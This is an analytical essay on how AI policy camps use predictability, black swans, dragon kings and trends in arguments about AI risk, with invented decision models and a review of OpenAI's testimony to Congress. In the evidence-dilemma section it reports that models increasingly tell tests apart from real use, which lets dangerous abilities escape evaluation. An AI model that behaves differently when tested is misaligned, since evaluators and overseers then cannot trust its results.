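# How AI policy camps use predictability and surprise in arguments about AI risk

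## Black swans, dragon kings and trends

People who argue about AI policy disagree about whether anyone could see an AI catastrophe coming, and how early. The disagreement mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some participants point to steady trends in what these models can do, some to self-reinforcing processes that give warning signs, and some to surprises that nobody can forecast. Choosing one of these descriptions frames the debate before anyone argues for a policy. Much of the vocabulary comes from the study of market crashes, earthquakes and other extreme events, where the essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb gave "black swan" its present meaning and the physicist Didier Sornette introduced the term "dragon king".

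In the trend framing, a dangerous AI model is the next point on a measured curve, so people can foresee the danger by extending the curve. Someone applying this framing to AI models capable of serious cyberattacks would begin with measurements. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, gives models hacking tasks and estimates how long a task can be, in human expert time, before a model stops completing it reliably. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI says it estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

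Someone who thinks in feedback loops would look at how companies build the models. Models that write good code help their developers build better models, which write better code, and hacking skill rises too. Recursive self-improvement usually means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. The feedback framing is the claim that such a self-reinforcing mechanism will produce a break from the trend, and that people who watch the mechanism will see warning signs.

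The danger can also seem to come without warning. The surprise framing is the claim that nobody can forecast its timing, form or even existence. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, describe the skill of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as a "step-change" over earlier models. An exploit is a working method of attacking a software flaw. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and also found a major advance in exploit development. Yet according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Someone who knew only what Anthropic had set out to teach would have had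 little reason to expect it.

### Black swans

Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, defines a black swan as an event with three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. And after it happens, people concoct explanations that make it look predictable.

Whether an event is a black swan depends on what the observer expected. In a footnote to a revised version of the prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb says the most severe misreading of his idea is to look for an "objective Black Swan" that would be one for every observer. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. An AI model's abilities can also surprise some people and not others. Anthropic's staff saw what Mythos Preview could do in internal tests and restricted its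 release for that reason, while a software company that first learned of it from the news had no advance notice.

*A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes this dependence on the observer mathematically. It shows that black swans can occur even in an unchanging world, if people treat a rare event as impossible and misjudge how much they would lose from it. The usual assumption is that black swans come from a changing world. The paper's example is the bank Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt within 72 hours. According to the paper, the bank's capacity to bear losses stayed the same over those three days, and only investors' perception of it changed.

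Taleb places the grey swan between the black swan and the ordinary event. In the glossary of his 2007 book, he describes it as an event, such as an earthquake or a market crash, that people can partly take into account but whose properties they cannot calculate precisely.

A weakness of the definition, which matters in any political use of it, is that apparent predictability in hindsight can be a reason either to apply the label or to withhold it. Many observers called the Covid-19 pandemic a black swan, and Taleb objected that it was "wholly predictable". Vermeulen points out in *The black swan paradox* that, according to the third attribute, people will say this after a real black swan. He adds that the September 2001 attacks, Taleb's own standard case, had precedents, such as the 1994 seizure of a French airliner by hijackers who intended to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. He proposes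 separating warnings that people gave beforehand, in a form someone could act on, from explanations they supplied afterwards, which requires a dated record.

Even a record of dated predictions can mislead, because a warning may change the outcome. Taleb imagines a legislator who forces airlines to install locked, bulletproof cockpit doors just before September 11, 2001. The September 11 attacks do not happen, the doors look like a waste of money, and the legislator loses office.

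### Dragon kings

In many natural and social systems the sizes of large events follow a power law. Write X for the size of an event. The probability that it exceeds some size x then falls off as

P(X > x) ∝ x^(−a)

where the exponent a sets how quickly large events thin out. If a is 1, events twice as large are half as frequent, and that ratio holds all the way up. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, collects estimates of a: about 3 for daily moves in the Dow Jones index, about 1 for the populations of cities, about 2/3 for Californian earthquakes and about 0.4 for the intensity of wars. The lower the exponent, the more the largest events dominate the total.

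When event sizes follow a power law, the largest events are not a separate kind. On this view, a great earthquake starts like a small one but keeps growing. Sornette argues that some extremes, which he calls dragon kings, are larger than the power law implies because a distinct mechanism, often positive feedback, produced them. For example, Paris is several times larger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest, which he attributes to centuries of centralised government. Similarly, when a composite material breaks under load, the final rupture releases many times more energy than the largest of the small cracks before it.

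An invented example shows what evidence such a claim needs. Suppose insurers have a record of 1,000 cyber incidents, each costing at least $1 million, and the losses follow a power law with a = 1. The chance that an incident costs more than x million dollars is then 1/x. *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) notes that the largest of n events typically grows as n^(1/a), so the largest loss here would be about $1 billion. Suppose the record also contains a loss of $50 billion. The expected number of incidents above that size is 1,000 × 1/50,000 = 0.02, so only about one such record in fifty would contain one by chance. An investigator would have good reason to look for a special mechanism, perhaps a flaw in a program that every victim used.

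The verdict depends heavily on the exponent. With a = 0.5, the chance of exceeding x is 1/√x, the expected number of losses above $50 billion is about 4.5, and the event is ordinary. The verdict also depends on how the investigator assembled the record. Sornette and Ouillon discuss a 42-year series of Colorado River floods to which other researchers had added a flood from more than a thousand years ago. The largest flood in a millennium should be much larger than the largest in four decades, so the old flood's size alone doesn't make it an outlier.

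Sornette's example from finance shows most clearly how a mechanism can make ordinary statistics fail. The Nasdaq index falls 10% in one day about once in 1,000 trading days, or once in four years. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would have a probability of one in a billion and occur about once in 4 million years. Crashes of that size have happened repeatedly within living memory. The independence assumption is wrong because, in a crash, one day's selling causes the next day's.

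Extreme events may have precursors because the amplifying mechanism has to build up first, and the build-up can leave traces. When a system that restoring forces keep near a steady state approaches a threshold, those forces weaken. The system then takes longer to recover from small shocks, its fluctuations grow, and parts that used to move separately begin to move together. In *Mastering Uncertainty*, Sornette (2025) finds these signs in ecosystems, epileptic brains and market bubbles. He claims only that they reveal an approaching shift, not when it will happen, and compares this to a doctor who recognises risk factors and symptoms but cannot name the day a patient will fall ill. In the 2009 paper he uses the example of a ruler balanced upright on a finger. The ruler will fall because its position is unstable, and it hardly matters which breath of air tips it over.

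Some dragon kings may come without such signs. Sornette and Ouillon allow that dragon kings could arrive at random if they depend only on the size of the system. An analyst might then estimate how often they occur but could not predict when the next one will come. Sornette and Ouillon also call the field "very delicate and difficult", partly because data are scarce. The successful predictions that Sornette lists, including the 2008 peak in the oil price, come from his own group, and they are hard to judge without a count of the false alarms.

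Sornette offers dragon kings as a refutation of black swans, but the two ideas are less opposed than this suggests. *Prediction* (Sornette and Osorio, 2010) treats black swans as events from the tail of a power law that strike with no precursor. Sornette and Ouillon call that view dangerous because in a world of pure surprises "no one can be responsible". Taleb's glossary, however, lists earthquakes and market crashes, the standard power-law cases, as grey swans. His definition of a black swan also concerns what an observer expected, while Sornette's definition of a dragon king concerns what produced the event, so a single disaster can be a dragon king and also a black swan for everyone who was not watching the mechanism. The point about responsibility still holds, because people whose job was to look out for a disaster can call it a black swan to excuse missing it.

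### Trends and changes of regime

Extrapolating means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. AISI fits an exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time. Its February estimate of that doubling time looked robust, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Data from METR, a nonprofit that makes similar measurements for software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

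Then two new models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above the trend line. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with 80% reliability. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours requires about 4.9 doublings, which would take 23 months at the faster of AISI's two rates and 39 months at the slower. Mythos Preview, which AISI reported on within months of the February estimate, completed all six of the longest tasks in the collection, each of eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI does not know whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

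Extrapolation works while the process that produced the past measurements continues. Sornette and Osorio write that a standard family of statistical predictors is close to the best possible as long as there is "no change of regime", meaning that the coefficients of the process stay the same. When the regime changes, past data can be worse than useless because they inspire false confidence. For example, measurements of how easily water flows as it cools from 20°C to 1°C would form a smooth curve, with no sign that the water will soon freeze.

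A regime change in AI could speed progress up or slow it down. Recursive self-improvement would steepen the curve, and a shortage of chips or electricity would flatten it. A single point above the trend line does not show the cause, since a feedback loop, a better training method or a lucky run could produce it. The link between capability and harm can also change if defenders use the same models to repair their software before attackers exploit it.

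### Four senses of "predictable"

A person who calls a disaster predictable may mean that it was bound to happen, or that people could have known when it would happen, what form it would take, or how bad it would be. One of these claims can easily be true when another is false. Seismologists know that California will have another large earthquake but cannot give the date. Anyone watching Sornette's ruler knows that it will fall but not which way.

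In the quarrel over Covid-19, Vermeulen observes, some people use "the event" to mean the viral outbreak and others use it to mean the worldwide consequences. The World Health Organization had issued thousands of epidemic alerts in 25 years, so another outbreak was very likely, but none of the earlier ones had done such extreme damage so fast. Taleb could therefore be right that a pandemic was foreseeable even if his opponents are right that its severity was not.

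AISI's curve gives only partial evidence about when AI cyberattacks will happen. The institute states that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how skills from the tests will carry over to defended, real-world systems. The curve gives no evidence about the form of an attack, which might be a blackout, a bank failure or a quiet theft of secrets, and little about its severity, which also depends on the defenders. Someone who believes in feedback loops may be confident that a break will come without knowing when. Someone who thinks nobody can foresee the form of the first serious attack may still consider such an attack close to certain. Much apparent disagreement about whether AI risk is predictable is between people who are thinking of different things, such as whether an event will happen, when, in what form or how severe it will be.

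### What is left without a record of catastrophes

Some writers on AI policy already use these ideas; the legal scholar Noam Kolt, for example, titled an article "Algorithmic Black Swans". The main objection to applying them to AI is that there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the tail of the distribution. Sornette's test requires many ordinary events to compare the extreme one with. An analyst could extrapolate from a record of lesser AI incidents, but that assumes that catastrophes come from the same process as small failures, and under the dragon-king hypothesis they come from a different one.

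More incidents would not quickly solve this problem because, as Taleb's glossary explains, statisticians need data to identify the distribution they face, but they need to know the distribution to judge how much data is enough. The glossary also warns against mistaking absence of evidence for evidence of absence. The lack of recorded AI catastrophes therefore gives little support to any confident estimate of the risk, whether low or high.

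The objection does not rule out studying mechanisms. Researchers can ask what would turn a small failure into a large one and measure the contributing factors, such as the share of AI development done by AI systems or the number of organisations that depend on the same model. They can also check whether defenders take longer to recover after each new generation of models, by analogy with the slow recovery that precedes a shift in other systems. Nobody has shown that such measures would give warning of an AI disaster, so they justify closer study but cannot supply a probability. Taleb's advice, which does not depend on a fitted curve, is to worry less about improving the forecast and more about surviving its errors.

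Sornette reports that he and Dmitry Chernov examined more than 500 industrial, environmental and technological disasters and repeatedly found that the organisation had suppressed signs of danger. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had data showing that damage to its rubber seals rose sharply in the cold, but managers launched at 2°C. A danger that a company's own engineers can foresee may still surprise everyone outside the company. This seems to me the most useful point in this literature for AI, because developers see their models before anyone else does.

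### The camps

The people who use these descriptions in AI policy fall into loose camps, which share a policy preference but not necessarily a view of the risk. Many developers of frontier AI want to keep building under rules, and some of them favour pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Sceptics of sudden change put more weight on resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harm without having predicted its form. Campaigners seek a pause, or a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass people. Legislators and regulators have to write rules before these disputes are settled, and they disagree about how much to require and of whom. Views also differ within each camp. For example, two campaigners may want the same ban, one because she thinks the trend shows danger approaching and the other because he thinks nobody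 can tell at what point AI becomes dangerous.

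## What a claim about predictability adds to a policy argument

Two people can agree about whether an AI disaster would be predictable and still reasonably want opposite policies. A belief about predictability affects a decision only in combination with other judgments, such as how likely the danger is, how bad it would be and whether the proposed policy would work. A small model shows how these judgments combine. Its numbers are invented, not estimates of AI risk.

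### Acting early or waiting

Suppose a government must choose between imposing safety rules on frontier AI developers now and waiting for better evidence. Let p be the chance that the danger is real and L the loss if it strikes. Acting early costs C, whether or not the danger is real. If the government waits and the danger is real, there is a chance q of timely warning, meaning that the danger shows itself early enough for someone to act on it. The government then pays K, the cost of acting late, and avoids L. Without timely warning it suffers L. The expected loss from waiting is

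W = p[qK + (1 − q)L]

Early action may work only in part, so let e be the share of the danger that it removes. A government that acts early pays C and still faces the rest of the danger, which gives an expected loss of C + (1 − e)W. That is smaller than W when

C < eW

Suppose p = 0.02 and, in billions of dollars, L = 1000, K = 20 and C = 5. Assume for now that early action works completely (e = 1). If q is 0.9, then W = 0.02 × (18 + 100) = 2.36, which is less than 5, so the government should wait. If q is 0.5, then W = 0.02 × (10 + 500) = 10.2, so it should act early. The threshold is near q = 0.77, below which the government should act early. The danger is equally likely and severe in both cases, and only the chance of warning differs.

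Other judgments can outweigh that difference. A government that puts p at 5% and q at 0.9 expects to lose 5.9 by waiting, so it should act early even though warning is likely. If it instead puts p at 0.5% and q at 0.5, it expects to lose 2.55 by waiting and should wait.

q covers the whole response, not just the chance that a test detects the danger, so it is easy to overestimate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) breaks a response into four steps: people detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and intervene. If each step has a 90% chance of happening in time, given that the earlier ones did, q is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The expected loss from waiting is then about 7.1, and early action is better even though every step looks reliable. Waiting is justified only if each step has a chance of at least about 94%. The multiplication is rough, since the steps can overlap and an automatic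 limit can trigger before anyone understands the problem. But it explains how people can see a danger and still not act in time. Before the Challenger launch, for example, engineers had the data, but the response failed at the decision step.

### Why surprise serves both sides

Now hold q at 0.5 and let e vary. Waiting still costs 10.2, so early action pays only if e is above 5/10.2, or about 0.49. A rule that removes 60% of the danger is worth its price and a rule that removes 40% is not. The threshold depends on how much warning the government expects:

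| Chance of timely warning (q) | Expected loss from waiting (W) | Smallest e at which early action pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.36 | none |
| 0.75 | 5.3 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 10.2 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 15.1 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 20 | 0.25 |

The surprise framing tends to lower both q and e. If nobody can foresee the danger, timely warning is less likely, which favours precaution. But legislators who cannot foresee the danger will also struggle to write a rule that prevents it, which favours restraint. Suppose an official starts with q = 0.9 and e = 1, then becomes convinced that AI will surprise everyone. If her estimates fall to q = 0.5 and e = 0.6, then eW is 6.12 and she should switch from waiting to acting. If e falls to 0.4 instead, eW is 4.08 and she should go on waiting. The same belief about surprise can therefore support either choice, depending on how far it lowers e. Advocates of regulation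 who mention only the lower chance of warning, and opponents who mention only the difficulty of writing good rules, each leave out an effect that counts against their position.

The effect of unpredictability on a policy argument depends on what can't be foreseen. Uncertainty about timing mostly lowers q. Uncertainty about form mostly lowers e, and only for policies aimed at one form of danger. A requirement to screen users' questions about pathogens does little against a financial collapse, while tested backups and a reliable way to shut systems down would help in many emergencies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that some safeguards block hazardous actions without anyone having to detect a specific danger first. So anyone who cites surprise as a reason for policy restraint has to explain why broad safeguards would fail too, and anyone who cites it as a reason for restrictions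 on AI has to name a measure that works without a forecast.

### Six combinations of framing and policy

Each of the three framings can support either a permissive policy, which leaves developers largely free for now, or a restrictive one. Either way, the argument needs a further premise.

| Framing | Premise needed for a permissive policy | Premise needed for a restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|
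| Trend | The curve reaches dangerous levels late enough for people to prepare as they go | Preparation takes longer than the time the curve leaves |
| Feedback | Warning signs appear while someone can still interrupt the process, and that person will do so | Once the process takes hold, it outruns any response |
| Surprise | Rules written now would miss the danger, and society could recover from it | Harm could be irreversible, and some measures work without knowing its form |

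The policy conclusion depends mostly on the premises, which are more about institutions and remedies than about AI. For instance, the argument in the trend row depends as much on how long a legislature takes to pass a law as on the slope of the curve. A trend can even remove the reason for waiting. If the curve is good evidence, the government already has its warning, and if it accepts that evidence but waits for more, it has to say what further evidence it expects.

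Writers who start from surprise reach different remedies. In his article on algorithmic black swans, Kolt argues that AI abilities can emerge without warning, and he favours regulation. To support regulation, he also argues that companies face pressure to outpace competitors and do not bear the social cost of the harm they cause. He recognises that nobody knows which rules will work. Three of his five principles call for diverse strategies whose failures are unrelated, strategies that can grow with the problem, and continual experiments with new ones. Another would give worst-case outcomes more weight in cost-benefit analysis.

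Jin and Lee (2025), in *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, call black swans inevitable in complex AI systems, but they propose controlled exposure to rare events rather than a prohibition. Developers would run these tests in simulations or at small scale, so that recoverable failures make the systems stronger. This works only if developers can learn about large failures from small ones, which the dragon-king hypothesis gives some reason to doubt. The paper's proof also supports a weaker claim than inevitability. Its central theorem shows that in any setting with at least three states and two steps, some distortion in a decision-maker's picture of the world leads to a disastrous choice. It does not show that real developers have that distortion.

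### The Collingridge dilemma

In a 1980 book, the British historian of science David Collingridge described why both early and late action to control a technology can fail. Genus and Stirling quote the passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, people could control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". Companies, customers and workers by then depend on the technology and will resist changes to it.

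In the model, this makes e low early and K high late. If K rises from 20 to 300 and q stays at 0.9, waiting costs 0.02 × (270 + 100) = 7.4, and early action is better if it removes at least 68% of the danger. If K is above 250 and early action would remove all of the danger, acting early is better even when warning is certain. Someone who says "we will see it coming" therefore also has to show that people could then reduce the danger at a tolerable cost.

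Collingridge still thought control was possible. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply, and keeping alternatives open. Drawing on cases such as nuclear power and the space shuttle, he warned against long lead times, very large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling also describe his "hedging circle", in which energy planners forecast generous growth in demand and build power stations to meet it, and consumers then adjust to the plentiful supply, so the forecast comes true. Rapid progress in AI could likewise be partly the result of people believing in it, because those who expect it help to pay for the data centres that produce it.

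*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well since Collingridge wrote, which weakens the bleakest reading of the dilemma. A new technology often does harm through familiar mechanisms, such as air pollution from combustion, which regulators can anticipate without understanding the technology itself. Even civilian nuclear power, his leading example, has a better record than its critics expected. Operators built in several layers of protection, and the risk was concentrated in a small number of facilities with competent staff. The article attributes about 35 early deaths and 4,000 projected cancer deaths to the Chernobyl accident, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States in 2010 alone.

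AI fits this hopeful account only in part. The article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the things that remain hard to manage, and a general-purpose model fits that description. But only a few companies train the most capable models, so regulators have few companies to watch. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) recalls that early attempts to regulate cyberspace sometimes went too far, and adds that AI mostly speeds up or transforms activities that existing jurisdictions cover. The dilemma is therefore less severe for an AI model that gives bad medical advice than for one that behaves in a way regulators have never dealt with.

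### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the problem specific to AI, the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations.

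Some of the report's findings suggest that q is lower than it looks. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, a problem the report calls the "evaluation gap". In one study, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. Developers also do not disclose everything they know about their models.

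Other findings are relevant to e. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold does not measure. As the technology changes, a rule can therefore miss some of the models it was meant to cover.

A government facing this dilemma can also pay for evidence. In the model, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the expected loss from waiting by 7.84. If the best available rule would remove only 40% of the danger, monitoring that raised q this much for less than 7.84 would be better than either imposing the rule or waiting without monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends similar measures, including more transparency from frontier developers and reporting that generates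 evidence for policymakers. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce such measures, including incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, though it is too early to know how useful they are.

Monitoring also has limits. A company can report only what its tests reveal, and a danger can develop faster than the reports come out. The safety report's leaders, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, faced a mild form of the second problem. They explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to publish an update to the 2025 edition because a single annual report could not keep up.

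Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give a reason to think the two sides of the dilemma are unequal. When harm spreads through connected systems, the harm from delay multiplies, while the burden of early rules often only adds up. If harm doubles every week, a four-week delay makes it 16 times larger, whereas imposing a rule four weeks sooner adds four weeks of compliance. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders helps most before anyone has complete information and helps little later. They conclude that regulators should sometimes act on interim test results and revise the rules as they learn. The argument is sound for harms that spread in this way. Whether a given AI risk does so depends on how tightly AI systems connect to one another and to things such as power grids, which they leave to later work on specific cases.

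### Precaution against ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reject weighing costs and benefits for one class of risks. Under their version of the precautionary principle, people should not take an action with a suspected risk of severe harm to public health or the environment worldwide unless it is nearly certain to be safe, and those who propose the action bear the burden of proof. The principle covers only harm that is systemic, meaning that it spreads through the whole system, and that could end in ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. Their clearest example is human extinction.

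They give two arguments for treating ruin differently. The first is that small risks of ruin accumulate. If each exposure carries a chance r of ruin, the probability of ruin after n independent exposures is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With r at one in ten thousand, that is about 63% after ten thousand exposures, and it approaches certainty as exposures continue. The second is that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is effectively infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh it. Evidence also cannot settle the matter in time, because it would become conclusive only once ruin had happened.

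When L is very large, predictability hardly matters in the model unless warning is almost certain. With L at 1,000,000 and q at 0.9, for example, waiting costs about 2,000, and early action is worthwhile if it removes just 0.25% of the danger. Doubt about scientific models is therefore no reason to relax. Taleb and his co-authors argue the same about climate change, saying that the less people trust the models, the more caution they need.

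Taleb and colleagues apply the principle to genetically modified crops, which could spread uncontrollably, but not to small-scale nuclear power. They consider ordinary risk management enough for the latter, because an accident's effects would be mostly local and experts have studied them extensively. Extending the principle to AI would require a similar distinction. A permanent loss of human control over AI would count as ruin, but a cyberattack that closes hospitals for a month would not, however terrible.

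Defenders of the principle answer the common complaint that it sacrifices the gains from new technology by holding that no gain can compensate for ruin. Treating ruin as infinitely bad creates a more serious difficulty. A ban might also carry some tiny chance of ruin, for example by preventing the discovery of a defence against a future pandemic. Both options then have infinite expected harm, and the principle gives no basis for choosing between them. Taleb and colleagues avoid this in part by treating some risks as practically zero, such as those from natural variations, which the Earth has survived for billions of years. AI has no comparable record, so somebody has to judge which scenarios are credible enough to count.

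The dispute over crops shows why that judgment matters. The Parrott Lab, a plant-genetics laboratory at the University of Georgia, objected that the scenario of worldwide famine ignores biological realities. When a biologist criticised the paper, Taleb accused the critic of a "carpenter fallacy", the mistake of treating knowledge of a craft as relevant to an argument about risk. The statistician Gelman (2015) liked that reply, but it goes too far, because the principle applies only if harm can spread through the whole system, and whether a gene can cause such harm is a question for biologists. A general argument about uncertainty in AI likewise cannot replace an explanation of how the harm would spread and why people could not stop it.

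### Rivals, lasting rules and lost benefits

The model assumes one decision-maker, but AI has many developers in several countries. A rule can remove only the danger that comes from the developers it binds. If they account for half of the danger, e cannot exceed 0.5, which is just above the threshold of 0.49 in the earlier example. If the rule also lets less careful rivals take the lead, e could be negative. Bengio and colleagues describe competitive pressure on companies, which risk losing customers if they delay a release for more testing, and on governments, which hesitate to slow their own industry if others will not do the same. An international agreement could raise e, but negotiating one takes time.

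The model also treats C as a single payment. A law that costs 5 a year for three years costs 15 in total, more than the 10.2 that waiting would cost when q is 0.5. Collingridge's advice to choose technologies that are easy to correct applies to rules as well. A law can expire unless legislators renew it, or it can delegate authority to an agency to change rules or thresholds without a new law. Waiting can also have irreversible effects, because nobody can recall the copies once a company publishes an AI model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

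C must also include what people lose when a useful technology arrives later, including any lives that an earlier medical advance would have saved. If that raises C to 12 while W stays at 10.2, waiting is better than even a completely effective rule. This matters most for people who argue from trends, because improving capabilities can bring benefits closer as well as dangers. Someone who extends a trend to estimate L should also use it to estimate C.

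## OpenAI: a smooth curve in essays, changing advice to Congress

OpenAI usually describes AI progress as the steady result of using more computing power, but its advice to the US Congress has changed. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed government licences for the most capable models. In 2025 he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In June 2026 the company wanted compulsory tests that could not block a release, and by September it was asking governments to agree on when development should slow or stop.

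### A licence for powerful models

Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities". He also wanted companies to test models before release, experts to keep the safety standards up to date, and governments to work out how to license AI globally.

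He went further in his spoken answers. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, he told Senator John Kennedy that he would first form an agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale "and can take that license away". Second, he would create safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself. The third step was audits by independent experts.

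The written testimony's argument is closer to the surprise framing, and it contains no curve of AI progress. Altman wrote that OpenAI "can't anticipate every beneficial use, potential abuse, or failure of the technology", and he concluded that developers should release models gradually and learn from how people use them. On its own, that policy is fairly permissive, because it lets the public discover some of the failures. A licence would deal with failures too serious to discover through public use, though Altman did not make this connection.

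OpenAI was already doing some of what a licence might require. It had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before release and had let outside researchers examine whether the model could act autonomously. A licensing rule would therefore have been less of a burden for OpenAI than for a competitor starting from nothing. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) notes that critics have made this complaint about both OpenAI and Anthropic.

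### Precise laws and a race with China

Two years later Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". This time the trend framing was at the centre of his written statement. Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, set out three regularities:

- A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount.
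- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year.
- Computers once needed about 20 years to beat people at a new benchmark, and now need one or two.

He called the scaling laws behind the first of these "incredibly precise". He was also confident that OpenAI would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before President Trump left office. He loosely defined AGI as a system that can tackle complex problems at human level in many fields. In 2016 his co-founder Greg Brockman had told a Senate hearing that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away.

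The regularities are rougher than the word "precise" suggests. Altman's example of falling costs is a 150-fold drop in price between early 2023 and mid-2024, but a tenfold annual decline would give only about a twentyfold drop over those roughly sixteen months. Scaling laws describe a model's overall performance and do not show when it will acquire a particular dangerous skill.

Altman used the curve to argue for investment in chips, energy and data centres. He acknowledged that the same capabilities would create new risks, but he offered OpenAI's own testing as the answer and requested no safety law in his written statement. A forecast of AGI within four years could equally support urgent regulation, if preparing for AGI takes longer than that. The race with China was the premise that led him to argue for investment instead.

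Altman used the word "disastrous" in an answer to Senator Ted Cruz, not in his written statement (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Cruz had asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's would be. Altman said that developers need computing power, algorithms and data, and that if American rules restrict any of these, people will choose a better product from somewhere else. He also said that self-regulation was insufficient and that a risk-based approach made sense. But when a senator asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, needed to set AI standards, the other three witnesses said yes and Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

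The change between the hearings comes partly from the questions, since Kennedy invited Altman to design a regulator and Cruz asked him about a bad one. The questions cannot explain all of the change, because requiring models to pass tests before release, with an agency that can withdraw a licence, is also a form of prior approval.

Altman explained the change by saying that "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of policy going too far. His example was the European Union, where he said a long process had delayed OpenAI's new products. That is evidence about the cost of rules (C in the earlier model), but not evidence that the danger had shrunk.

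The politics had also changed, since Trump had replaced Biden and dropped much of Biden's AI policy. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers at the hearing as "largely friendly and deferential". Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood.

Foreign competition is a more principled reason for the change, since American rules do not bind foreign rivals and Altman told Cruz that America's lead was "not a huge amount of time". But in 2023 he had already recognised that other countries were developing AI, and had concluded that licensing should be global. By 2025 he was citing foreign competition to argue against approval rules at home. It is impossible to tell from the transcript how much of the change was due to evidence and how much to his audience.

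### "The Gentle Singularity"

A month after the hearing, Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay about the point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to follow. He writes that humanity is "past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return, and a takeoff is a rapid rise in AI abilities to and beyond human level. The essay is calm, though both terms suggest something violent. He writes that exponential progress looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve".

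He is right about exponential curves. If capability doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(s/T) over the next s years, whatever the starting date. People at any point on the curve therefore see a nearly flat past and a steep future.

The essay also describes three feedback loops. Altman calls the use of AI tools to help build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and says that if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month, the rate of progress would be "quite different". In the other two loops, revenue from AI pays for more data centres, and robots may soon build more robots. If these loops are strong, T does not stay constant.

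Suppose, as an invented example, that capability first doubles in one year and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Capability after t years is then

y = 2/(2 − t)

The curve reaches 2 after one year, 4 after 18 months and 8 after 21 months, then grows without limit as t approaches two years. Shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments would stop any real process long before that. But the curve is smooth up to the two-year point, with no kink where it becomes dangerous, so smoothness is no evidence that change will be slow enough to manage.

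Altman treats these loops as part of the curve, without the break or warning signs that the feedback framing includes. He bases his reassurance on a separate claim, that people "are capable of adapting to almost anything" and that society "is resilient, creative, and adapts quickly". His evidence is that users soon got used to ChatGPT and that workers found new jobs after the industrial revolution. But adjusting to the industrial revolution took generations, so it is a weak guide to a period when a decade of research might take a year.

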